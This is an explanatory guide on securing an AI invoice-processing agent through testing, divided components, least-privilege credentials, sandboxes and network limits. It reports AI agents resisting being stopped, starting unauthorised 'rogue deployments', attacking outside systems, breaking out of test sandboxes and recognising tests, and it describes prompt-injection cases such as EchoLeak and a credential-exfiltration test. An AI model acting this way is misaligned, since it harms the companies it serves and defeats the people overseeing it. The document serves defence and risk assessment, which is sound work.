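A test is weak evidence about a deployment unless the agent has the same model version, harness, tools, permissions and approval steps that it will have at work. Testing the invoice agent requires a copy of the mailbox and the database, a dummy payment system, and a mixture of ordinary, confusing and forged invoices. Tests also need containment. Since its own incident, AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

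Even a perfect test result leaves considerable doubt about how often an agent will fail. Suppose the agent handles 300 test invoices without a serious error. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test rules out only failure rates above roughly 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the company processes 1,000 invoices a month, a 1% failure rate could mean ten serious errors a month. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean tests. The calculation also assumes that the test invoices resemble the real ones, but a fraudster will keep looking for a kind of forgery that the company didn't test.

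Tests should also last as long as the real work. When an agent's working text becomes too long, the harness may summarise it. Li and colleagues warn that this can silently remove an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions and resisted being stopped, with no attacker involved. An agent that passes a ten-minute test might therefore fail after several hours of work.

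Published benchmarks can't replace these tests. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks that measure how safely agents behave, and ran twelve models on four of them, covering harmful requests, prompt injection and the pursuit of goals in ways that break implicit rules. Kendall's W, which measures how well rankings agree, was 0.10. Identical rankings would score 1, and four random rankings would average 0.25, so a model's place on one benchmark wasn't useful for predicting its place on another.

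The benchmarks can still be useful, because refusing harmful requests and ignoring instructions hidden in an e-mail are different abilities, and a model may be good at the first but bad at the second. With only twelve models and four benchmarks, the analysis could also have missed modest agreement. But a buyer shouldn't accept a single "safety score" from a supplier. For the invoice agent, results on prompt injection matter more than results on refusing to write malware.

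The review also found that most benchmarks use sandboxes, and that how safe an agent appears depends partly on how realistic the environment is. The benchmarks focus more on outside attacks than on problems that come from the agent itself, and hardly any test robustness. Some of the best-known results are old. One benchmark found GPT-4 vulnerable to injected instructions 24–47% of the time, but that is weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

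### What METR's review adds

AI developers know far more about their models than customers do, but their assessments are uncertain too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger of misalignment in high-stakes settings, based partly on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

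In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described the review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

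An argument from limited capability becomes weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on this argument, citing the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment depended partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low.

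Better tests of alignment would help, but the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

Agents that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still fail in smaller ways. In a June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without permission. METR's October review offers even less reassurance about the invoice agent, which could pay a fraudster even if it couldn't cause a catastrophe.

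### Who accepts the remaining risk

The person who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable should have authority over whatever the company might lose. For the invoice agent, that is the finance director rather than the team that built it, which has an interest in seeing it used. The six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is a reasonable default, and the record should explain any departure from it.

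The record should list the tasks, the level of autonomy for each, the model version and tools, the worst credible outcome, and the test results, including the failures. Cotra complains that AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that others can verify or disprove. A company can make such claims in its own records. For example, an auditor could test in an afternoon the claim that "the agent can't release a payment, because it has no credential for the payment system", but would have no way to check the claim that "the agent is safe".

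It should also state who ran the tests, what they couldn't examine and whether anyone could change their conclusions, as METR did in its October review. The approval needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner, because a supplier may update the model even if the company changes nothing. If the finance director won't sign, the agent can still draft payments for a clerk to release.

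## Choosing between one broad agent and several narrow ones

A finance director who won't accept the risk of one agent with five tools can ask for several components that share the work, none of which can reach everything. Dividing the work limits what an attacker gains by hijacking one component, but it can also make the system worse at its job. It also protects the company less than you would expect from the number of components, because components built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

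### Services instead of a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which predates today's agents, proposed that advanced AI should take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task, instead of one agent that pursues goals across every domain. Some of the services would develop new ones, so together they could eventually do almost anything people wanted. This model, called Comprehensive AI Services, allows for agents, but only as one kind of product among others.

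A service can have a narrow task and still know a great deal. Drexler's example is translation, which improves with broad knowledge of the world. Even a system that translated far better than any human would still only translate text. Drexler therefore wants to limit a system's task and resources more than its knowledge.

Drexler argued that a single general agent would offer no compelling value beyond what narrow AI services could provide. Companies have since found many uses for general-purpose agents, so the case for services now rests mainly on safety. Drexler also acknowledged that services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous general agent, and that researchers would need to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

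### Bounded agents

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to systems whose parts are themselves agents. It defines an agent as bounded, relative to a set of goals, if a limit on its information, architecture, resources or affordances stops it from achieving all of them perfectly or from pursuing them without cost. A bounded agent can still be excellent at its own job. A calculator, for example, is bounded for proving theorems but practically unbounded for the arithmetic it supports.

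Different resources can limit different agents. A chess program that looks up stored positions is limited by its memory, so extra thinking time won't improve its moves, while one that calculates ahead plays better with more time. A designer who wants to restrict an agent therefore has to know which resource it depends on.

By this definition, every real agent is bounded for some goals, including the invoice agent. The proposal depends on designers choosing the bounds deliberately, under a principle that Hyland and colleagues call "controlled modularity". Designers clearly state what each agent can observe, infer and do, and what it is trying to achieve. They enforce this scope with permissions, audit trails, records of where information came from, and interfaces that accept only specified types of data. A tester can then check each agent against a short contract, which is easier than checking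 everything a general model might do.

They describe a monolithic system, in which one agent has broad, centralised capabilities, as a central point of failure for safety, robustness and alignment. This extends the idea of risk concentration to alignment. If the only model in a system has the wrong goal, no other component can act as a check on it.

The paper relies on arguments and on analogies to firms, markets and immune systems, and it reports no experiments. It acknowledges that bounded systems get less general capability from the same computing power. It also says the field still lacks a theory of when several agents outperform one on the same budget.

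### Three things to keep apart

The best-known advice on how to divide an agent comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* by Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and an agent with all three may fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

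Researchers had found the problem in products from Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab in the few weeks before Willison wrote. GitHub's tool for agents supplied the whole trifecta by itself, because it could open private code repositories, read public issue reports that anyone can write, and publish proposed code changes. Suppliers usually fix such flaws by blocking the route for leaking data, but a customer who combines tools from several suppliers can recreate the trifecta without any supplier knowing. Such routes are also easy to overlook, because an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click.

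Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to taking harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

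The rule also covers an agent that pays a fraudster without leaking any data, because a payment changes something. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to validate what it does. The limit applies to each session because a new session starts without any instructions the agent picked up earlier. That protection fails if the agent saved those instructions in its memory.

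Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and a person may approve a request without reading it. It also does little to protect outsiders, because an agent with internet access and no private data complies with the rule but could still act against them, as agents did in AISI's tests.

### Dividing the invoice agent

The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' e-mail, queries the finance database and releases payments. The company could replace it with three components and a clerk.

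| Component | What it can see | What it can do | Meta's properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, a language model | One e-mail and its attachments | Fill in a form with fixed fields | A |
| Matcher, an ordinary program | The form, purchase orders and supplier records | Draft a payment if everything matches, or pass the case on | No model to inject |
| Investigator, an agent | The e-mail, the form and one supplier's records | Write a note to the clerk | A and B |
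| Clerk | All of the above | Release or reject the payment in the bank's own system | A person |

Much of the protection comes from the form, whose fields accept only numbers, dates and a supplier from the company's list. A comments field would be convenient but could carry an attacker's instruction from the e-mail to the next model, so the form has none. It also has no field for a bank account, because the matcher takes the account from the supplier's record. An attacker who hijacks the reader can therefore misstate an invoice but can't redirect the money. The worst result is a draft payment to a real supplier for an open order, and the clerk can reject it. Requests to change bank details go straight to the clerk, who phones the supplier on a number already in the records.

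Only the invoices that don't match an order need the investigator. It reads untrusted text and private records together, so it must not be able to change anything or send anything out. Its note should be plain text, since an image or a link could carry data to an attacker. A hijacked investigator could still write a misleading note, so the clerk should see the original records alongside the note.

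The reader and the investigator can run on the same model, because separate sessions and credentials keep them apart. Neither has a tool for running code or browsing the web. If the company later wants to look up new suppliers online, it can add an agent that receives only the supplier's name and has no access to the database. That agent would have properties A and C.

### Objections to dividing the work

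Something has to decide which component works next. This may be an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among the others. If it has access to all their data and authority, the company has built a more complicated version of the single broad agent. Hyland and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, publishing their rules for allocating tasks, having several orchestrators check one another, and referring critical decisions to people.

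In the invoice system, the matcher does this job by a fixed rule, so there is no orchestrating model to hijack. Open-ended research is harder, because nobody can list the steps in advance and the orchestrator must read each result to plan the next step. Taking away the orchestrator's passwords doesn't help much if a database agent will carry out any order the orchestrator sends, so the database agent also has to refuse orders outside its own scope.

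Separate agents can also do together what none could do alone. One might find a flaw in a server, another might write the code to exploit it, and a third might have the network connection. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that testing each agent against its own limits can miss such combinations, but argue that people can read messages between agents more easily than the inner workings of a large model. Their argument is convincing when the messages are forms filled with numbers, but less so when they are free text, which agents can use to mislead each other or the people monitoring them.

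Drexler argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together count against that view, although a more varied system with monitored channels might behave better. Still, a company should test the assembled system as well as its parts, and should know every place where one component could leave a message for another.

Useful abilities may also be inseparable from dangerous ones. A model that can recognise a forged invoice can probably forge one too. Hyland and colleagues answer that designers can still restrict what a model is authorised to do, whatever it knows, and separate the power to propose an action from the power to approve it. The invoice system does this by letting only the clerk release money.

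A more practical objection is that handovers between agents lose information. A single agent has the whole history of a task, while members of a team have only what the others include in their messages. Researchers have measured this effect.

### What dividing the work does to performance

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It tests single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations, with the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the worst and best kinds of team.

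| Task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can study the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed doing. The messages between them used up computing budget that the single agent could spend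 on the task.

On average, teams performed about the same as single agents (−0.3%). Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best models of December 2026. If the threshold holds, stronger models should leave fewer tasks where a team is worth using for performance alone.

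A team's structure also affects how it handles errors. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator that checks their work. These numbers estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. The rate of failed tasks rose far less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of three on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with another model playing the customer. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. Across 13 valid combinations of model and business, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one, and its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average.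 The team also did worse in the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below the 45% threshold, by 13 and 22 points.

Most of the loss came from conversations in which the team reached its computing limit, although that limit was four times what the single agent used in a typical heavy conversation. Without a limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two weak cases, but used 5.5 times as much text.

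The team's design had a flaw that probably exaggerates the loss. The orchestrator wasn't given the descriptions of the database tools, so only a quarter of its instructions to change the database went through exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. When Yang and Shi gave it the descriptions in a small trial, 13 of 18 instructions went through, but they didn't repeat the full experiment. The flaw still shows how a handover can lose information. With one of the models, a single agent that planned and reviewed its work in much the same way, on the same budget, solved 36% of the telecom tasks, while the team solved 12%.

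The team made wrongful changes to the database in 43 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agent, a difference that could easily be chance. This is the result most relevant to safety. Having a policy adviser oversee the orchestrator is therefore no substitute for limiting which changes the database accepts.

Some of the benefits that other studies attribute to teams of agents may come from using more computing power. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same amount of reasoning text to answer questions that require linking several facts. Single agents consistently did as well or better. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that passing information along a chain can lose some of it but can't add any. They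 expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, for example because there is too much of it, or when the team gets more computing power.

These experiments mostly divide the reasoning among models that exchange messages. The invoice system mainly divides the access, and for most invoices only a short form passes between its parts, so it should lose much less performance. The company can check this by running both designs on the same test invoices. None of the experiments included an attacker, so they measure the performance lost by dividing an agent but not the main benefit.

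When a task depends on one continuous line of reasoning, a company can use a single agent and remove one of Meta's three properties instead. Meta describes an internal coding agent that can read and change production systems but takes in only material from trusted authors. The agent loses some useful sources of information but keeps all its context.

### When components fail together

The earlier comparison of one agent running ten systems with ten agents running one each assumed that the ten agents fail independently. Agents that share a model, a harness or a supplier don't, because a weakness in what they share can make several fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

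Suppose that each of ten components still has a 1% chance of failing, but a fifth of that chance comes from a weakness common to all ten. The chance that all ten fail is then approximately

0.2 × 0.01 + (0.8 × 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

or 0.2%. The first term is the shared weakness, and the second, the chance that all ten fail separately, is only about 10⁻²¹. The result is five times better than the single agent's 1%, but nowhere near the 10⁻²⁰ that independence would give. If harm grows with the square of the number of systems lost, as in the earlier example, the expected harm is about 0.29, compared with 1 for the single agent and 0.11 for ten independent ones.

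Dividing the work further wouldn't reduce the shared weakness. A hundred such components would still have a 0.2% chance of all failing together, while halving the shared part would halve that chance. An attack can also make the shared part much larger than a fifth. Someone who finds wording that reliably hijacks a model can send it to every component that runs the model and reads outside text. The matcher is safe from this attack because it has no model, and splitting the reader into five wouldn't make the matcher any safer.

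### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a different model for each component should reduce the errors they share, but probably by less than a buyer would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

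This makes it less effective to use one model to check another, because a checker tends to accept a mistake it would have made itself. Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

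Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that programs written independently by different people often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with twelve models and 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt, so giving the same model a different role in its instructions probably adds little independence.

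A difference in supplier is also weak evidence that two models are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that suppliers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little usable diversity even across 20 providers.

These studies all measured wrong answers or faulty code. They don't show how often two models follow the same injected instruction or exceed the same limit, so they can't be used to set the shared fraction in the calculation above. Still, an estimate of one fifth is probably optimistic for components that run on the same model, and may be optimistic for components that run on different ones.

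The safest check to pair with a model is therefore one that works differently. If the company can afford one more safeguard against forged invoices, a program that compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file is a better choice than a second model. A convincing letterhead doesn't affect the program's result, and the program costs almost nothing to run.

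## Limiting what the agent can reach

A program that checks account numbers protects the company only if the agent has no other way to pay. Dividing the work between components has a similar weakness, because components that share a password can each do whatever it allows. Both designs need limits on access that apply no matter what the model decides. The company has to set these limits for every component of a divided system, but they are easier to explain using the original invoice agent, which does the whole job with five tools.

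### Listing the access

The company starts by listing every tool, credential, logged-in session and network route the agent has. Each entry should record what the credential allows, which may be more than the tool needs. The invoice agent's e-mail tool only reads messages, but the mailbox password probably also allows sending and deleting them. Its database tool only runs queries, but the account behind it may be able to change records. An agent that can run code may be able to use these credentials directly, so the company should plan for everything they allow.

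The list takes some staff time and doesn't make the agent less useful, but it does go out of date. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a company can inspect a tool on its own computers and keep the same version, whereas an online tool's behaviour can change after the company approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends allowing only approved versions of approved tools and checking them regularly.

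A company without a list of its agents may first learn about one from an outsider. *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, an article from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 OpenClaw agents exposed online, many with default settings. Anyone who took over one of these agents would gain access to its files, credentials and browser sessions. The scan doesn't show how many had been hijacked.

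### An identity and credentials of its own

The agent needs its own account in each system it uses. If it uses a clerk's account, it gets all of the clerk's access, the logs record its actions as the clerk's, and the company can't block the agent without blocking the clerk. A separate account requires more administration and sometimes another software licence. If the logs show changes by a clerk who was on holiday at the time, the agent is probably using the clerk's account.

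The next step is to replace permanent passwords, which a thief can use until someone changes them, with credentials that expire. Least privilege requires access to end with the job, and the Australian Signals Directorate adds that an agent should lose any extra rights as soon as it finishes the part of the task that needed them. For each invoice, the company could issue a token that works for ten minutes and gives access to only one supplier's orders. A thief who stole the token would have at most ten minutes to use it.

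Expiry doesn't help while a hijacked agent is working, because its token is still valid. The token's narrow scope limits the damage in that case. Short-lived tokens can also interrupt long tasks, and the agent stops working if the service that issues them fails. An administrator can check for this control by trying yesterday's token, which should no longer work.

An agent is safer still if it never holds the credential. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC suggests using a proxy, a program that passes on the agent's requests and adds the credential itself. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay outside the agent's environment, and each session gets a limited token that Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user. A hijacked agent could still misuse its connection, but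 it couldn't give away the user's password.

### Separating reading from writing

The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders but not change them. It only needs to write draft payments, which it can add to a queue. With write access to the whole database, a hijacked agent could replace a supplier's bank details. That could be worse than a single forged payment, because the company would then send all later payments for that supplier to the fraudster.

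Permissions can be finer than "read" and "write". Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. For accounts, permission to add entries without changing old ones is often enough. This is less convenient for the company, since an agent that notices a misspelt address has to ask a clerk to correct it.

To check the limit, an administrator can log in to a copy of the database with the agent's credential and try to edit a supplier's record. Asking the agent to make the edit would be a worse test, because a refusal might come from the model rather than the database.

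Read access needs limits too. The agent doesn't need to see suppliers' bank details at all if a separate program checks the account numbers.

### Capping amounts and rates

Caps limit the damage when an agent misuses access it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rate limits, partly to interrupt tasks that run too long. Its guidance doesn't mention caps on amounts, but a company whose agent handles money needs those too.

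Suppose the company eventually lets the agent release routine payments to known accounts. The company pays 1,000 invoices a month averaging $800, or about $40,000 per working day. If the agent went wrong and made an $800 payment every ten seconds, it would spend $288,000 in an hour, although each payment would look normal. A daily cap of $60,000 would stop it after 75 payments, or twelve and a half minutes. If nobody noticed for three days, the company could lose at most $180,000 of the $2 million in its account.

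The bank or payment system has to enforce the cap, because an agent that has gone wrong may ignore a limit in its instructions. A cap will delay some legitimate payments. For example, 120 invoices totaling $96,000 might arrive in one day at the end of a month. Someone then has to approve the excess, and if that person raises the cap each time, it will soon be too high to limit losses.

Rate caps are useful even while the agent only drafts payments. A clerk who normally checks 50 drafts a day can't check 1,000 properly, so a false one could get through. A cap on database queries would slow an agent that began copying every supplier's records. Without caps, an agent stuck in a loop may go unnoticed until the model's provider sends an unusually large bill.

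### Running the agent in a sandbox

If the invoice agent opens a malicious attachment, a sandbox should contain the damage. According to Turner, the NCSC says that agents should always run in a sandbox and describes several degrees of isolation, from running alongside other programs with no separation to running on dedicated hardware.

Anthropic uses different sandboxes for different products. In the chat app, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, and the operating system limits where it can write files and blocks its network access by default. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It needs this stronger boundary because office workers are less able than programmers to judge whether a command is safe.

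NVIDIA advises blocking agents from writing files outside their workspace, because computers run some files automatically. An administrator can test the sandbox by putting a harmless file outside it and checking whether code inside can open the file.

Isolation creates practical problems. At first, Cowork stopped working whenever its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside the machine and left only code execution inside, so that the agent could still respond to the user and help fix the problem. The virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the security software that companies run on their computers. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

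A sandbox can also make an agent more convenient to use. In Claude Code, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work inside the boundary without asking about each step.

### Denying network connections by default

The network rule should allow only connections on a short list. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an e-mail make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Network limits are meant to keep the data from getting out even if the model obeys such an e-mail.

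The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, according to Turner. They range from allowing any connection to allowing none to the outside. The strictest level requires the model to run locally, which rules out models offered only as an online service. The invoice agent could work at a level in between, connecting only to the model's provider and to the proxy that fetches e-mails and orders.

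An agent that can reach only a fixed list of services can't look up a new supplier's website, and someone has to approve each service it needs later. When a fixed list would be too restrictive, a proxy can hold requests to unlisted services until a person approves them. NVIDIA recommends narrow lists partly because they reduce the number of approvals, and suggests adding company-wide bans that individual users can't override.

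The company can check the rule by trying to connect to an unlisted address from inside the sandbox. This check would have revealed the internet connection in Anthropic's misconfigured tests before any agent used it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

### Keeping supervision out of reach

The logs, the monitor and the off-switch should be on systems that the agent can't change. Otherwise an agent that goes wrong could also remove the evidence, by accident or because an attacker told it to. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents be unable to write to logs or change their own privileges, and that a person review any request to delete records. Mascellino reports that the NCSC also advises separating the place where the agent acts from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model.

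Separating the agent from its logs and monitor means maintaining a second environment, and engineers have to look in two places when they investigate a fault. The systems are not separate if the agent's credential can delete a log entry, or if one crash stops both the agent and its monitor.

### The invoice agent before and after

Suppose the mailbox holds 40,000 messages, the database covers 600 suppliers, and the company originally set up the agent with a clerk's accounts. The table shows the agent's access before and after the company applies these controls.

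| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A clerk's accounts with permanent passwords | Its own account, with tokens that expire after one invoice |
| E-mail | Can read, send and delete in a mailbox of 40,000 messages | Can read the message it is processing |
| Finance database | Can read and change the records of 600 suppliers, including bank details | Can read one supplier's open orders, without bank details |
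| Payments | Can release up to $2 million to any account | Can draft one payment to a supplier on file |
| Code | Can run any program on an office server | None |
| Network | Can connect to any address | Can connect to the model's provider and the proxy |
| Memory | Keeps notes between invoices | Starts afresh with each invoice |
| Logs | Can edit its own entries | No access |

Before the change, an attacker who hijacked the agent once could reach all 40,000 messages, the bank details of 600 suppliers and the full $2 million. Afterwards, the attacker could reach only one message, one supplier's open orders and one draft payment, which a clerk can reject.

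Restricting the agent also reduces the number of possible attack routes. Originally, outsiders could feed text to the agent through e-mails and web pages, and the agent could send e-mail, change records, run code, contact websites or make payments. Text from either source could lead to any of these five kinds of action, which made ten possible routes. The restricted agent has one source of outside text and one action with consequences, so only one route is left.

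The agent starts afresh so that an instruction planted in its memory can't affect later invoices.

A hijacked agent could still draft a payment for the wrong amount, or fail to draft one so that it goes out late. An attacker could also send 50 malicious invoices and get 50 chances to fool the clerk. The company has also given up some automation, since clerks must now handle new suppliers, changed bank details and missing orders.

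### What instructions and built-in safeguards can do

Without the necessary credential, the agent can't pay an unknown account even if it tries. Telling it never to make such payments is much easier, and the company should do that too, but instructions and training only affect what a model tends to do.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Chhabra and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded 50% of the time against eight defences. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded about 5–6% of the time. The two results come from different tests, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

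Even 5–6% is too high for an agent that can empty a bank account. If 20 persistent attackers each have a 5.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. This assumes the attacks are independent and as effective as those in the benchmark. Real attackers may learn less from each failure, but they can make more than 100 attempts.

A model is even less likely to resist when a trusted user unknowingly passes on the attack. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like an ordinary task but also told it to send out secret credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's own safeguards rely partly on what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on access to files and network connections would have stopped the attack.

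Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check actions before they run. It catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic describes it as one layer of protection to use inside a sandbox.

No one seems to have published an experiment that runs the same prompt injections against the same agent with and without outside limits. Such an experiment might find that the model obeys the injections about as often either way, because restricting a credential doesn't make a model harder to fool, but the limits would reduce the harm when it obeys. If an attacker with a 5.5% chance of success could take the full $2 million, the expected loss would be $110,000. Under the new limits, the attacker gets nothing unless the clerk also approves a false draft, and even then the money would go to a supplier on file.

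### What models do when a sandbox has a gap

Anthropic has tested what its models do when a sandbox is insecure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

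*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5 in 39%. The two lower rates are below the rate of reaching outside the sandbox, which is a fifth to a third, probably because a model can reach outside without using what it finds there.

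The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but a secure sandbox is no less necessary. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real work harder to predict. The choice of model also matters, because a company using the same faulty sandbox could see a twelvefold difference in the rate of this behaviour just by switching versions.

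Instructions do help. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. If a model did so in a third of cases, that reduction would bring the rate down to about 1.3%. The scenarios were deliberately tempting, so neither figure can be used to predict how often an invoice agent would leave a well-built sandbox. But describing the rules takes almost no effort, and any company can do it.

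### Limits can fail too

Sandboxes, proxies and permission systems are software, so they can have bugs, and people can misconfigure them. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up well, while the parts Anthropic built around it failed. For example, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project.

In another case, data could leave Cowork through a web address that the product needed and the network rules correctly allowed. Anthropic now assumes that an agent allowed to contact an address can use everything available there, and has restricted what Cowork can do at that address. The invoice agent's proxy needs similar restrictions, because limiting the agent to two network connections won't protect the supplier records if the proxy accepts any database command.

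After the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It then reviewed its recent internal tests and found several mistakes in sandbox configurations that models had exploited. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems, and Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox itself. Configuration mistakes were therefore the more common problem in these tests, but OpenAI's agents showed that models can also break through a barrier.

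Several layers of controls help if they don't share the same mistake. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that guidance American agencies published in October treats the model, the harness, the computer and the network as separate places for controls. An administrator who copies the same faulty settings into two of these layers loses the benefit of having both.

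For the invoice agent, withholding the payment credential works well alongside the bank's own cap, because different organisations control the two limits. The company should also prefer standard sandbox software to software it writes itself. It should repeat its checks after any change to the agent or the network, because someone who opens a connection for another program may not know that the invoice agent can use it too.

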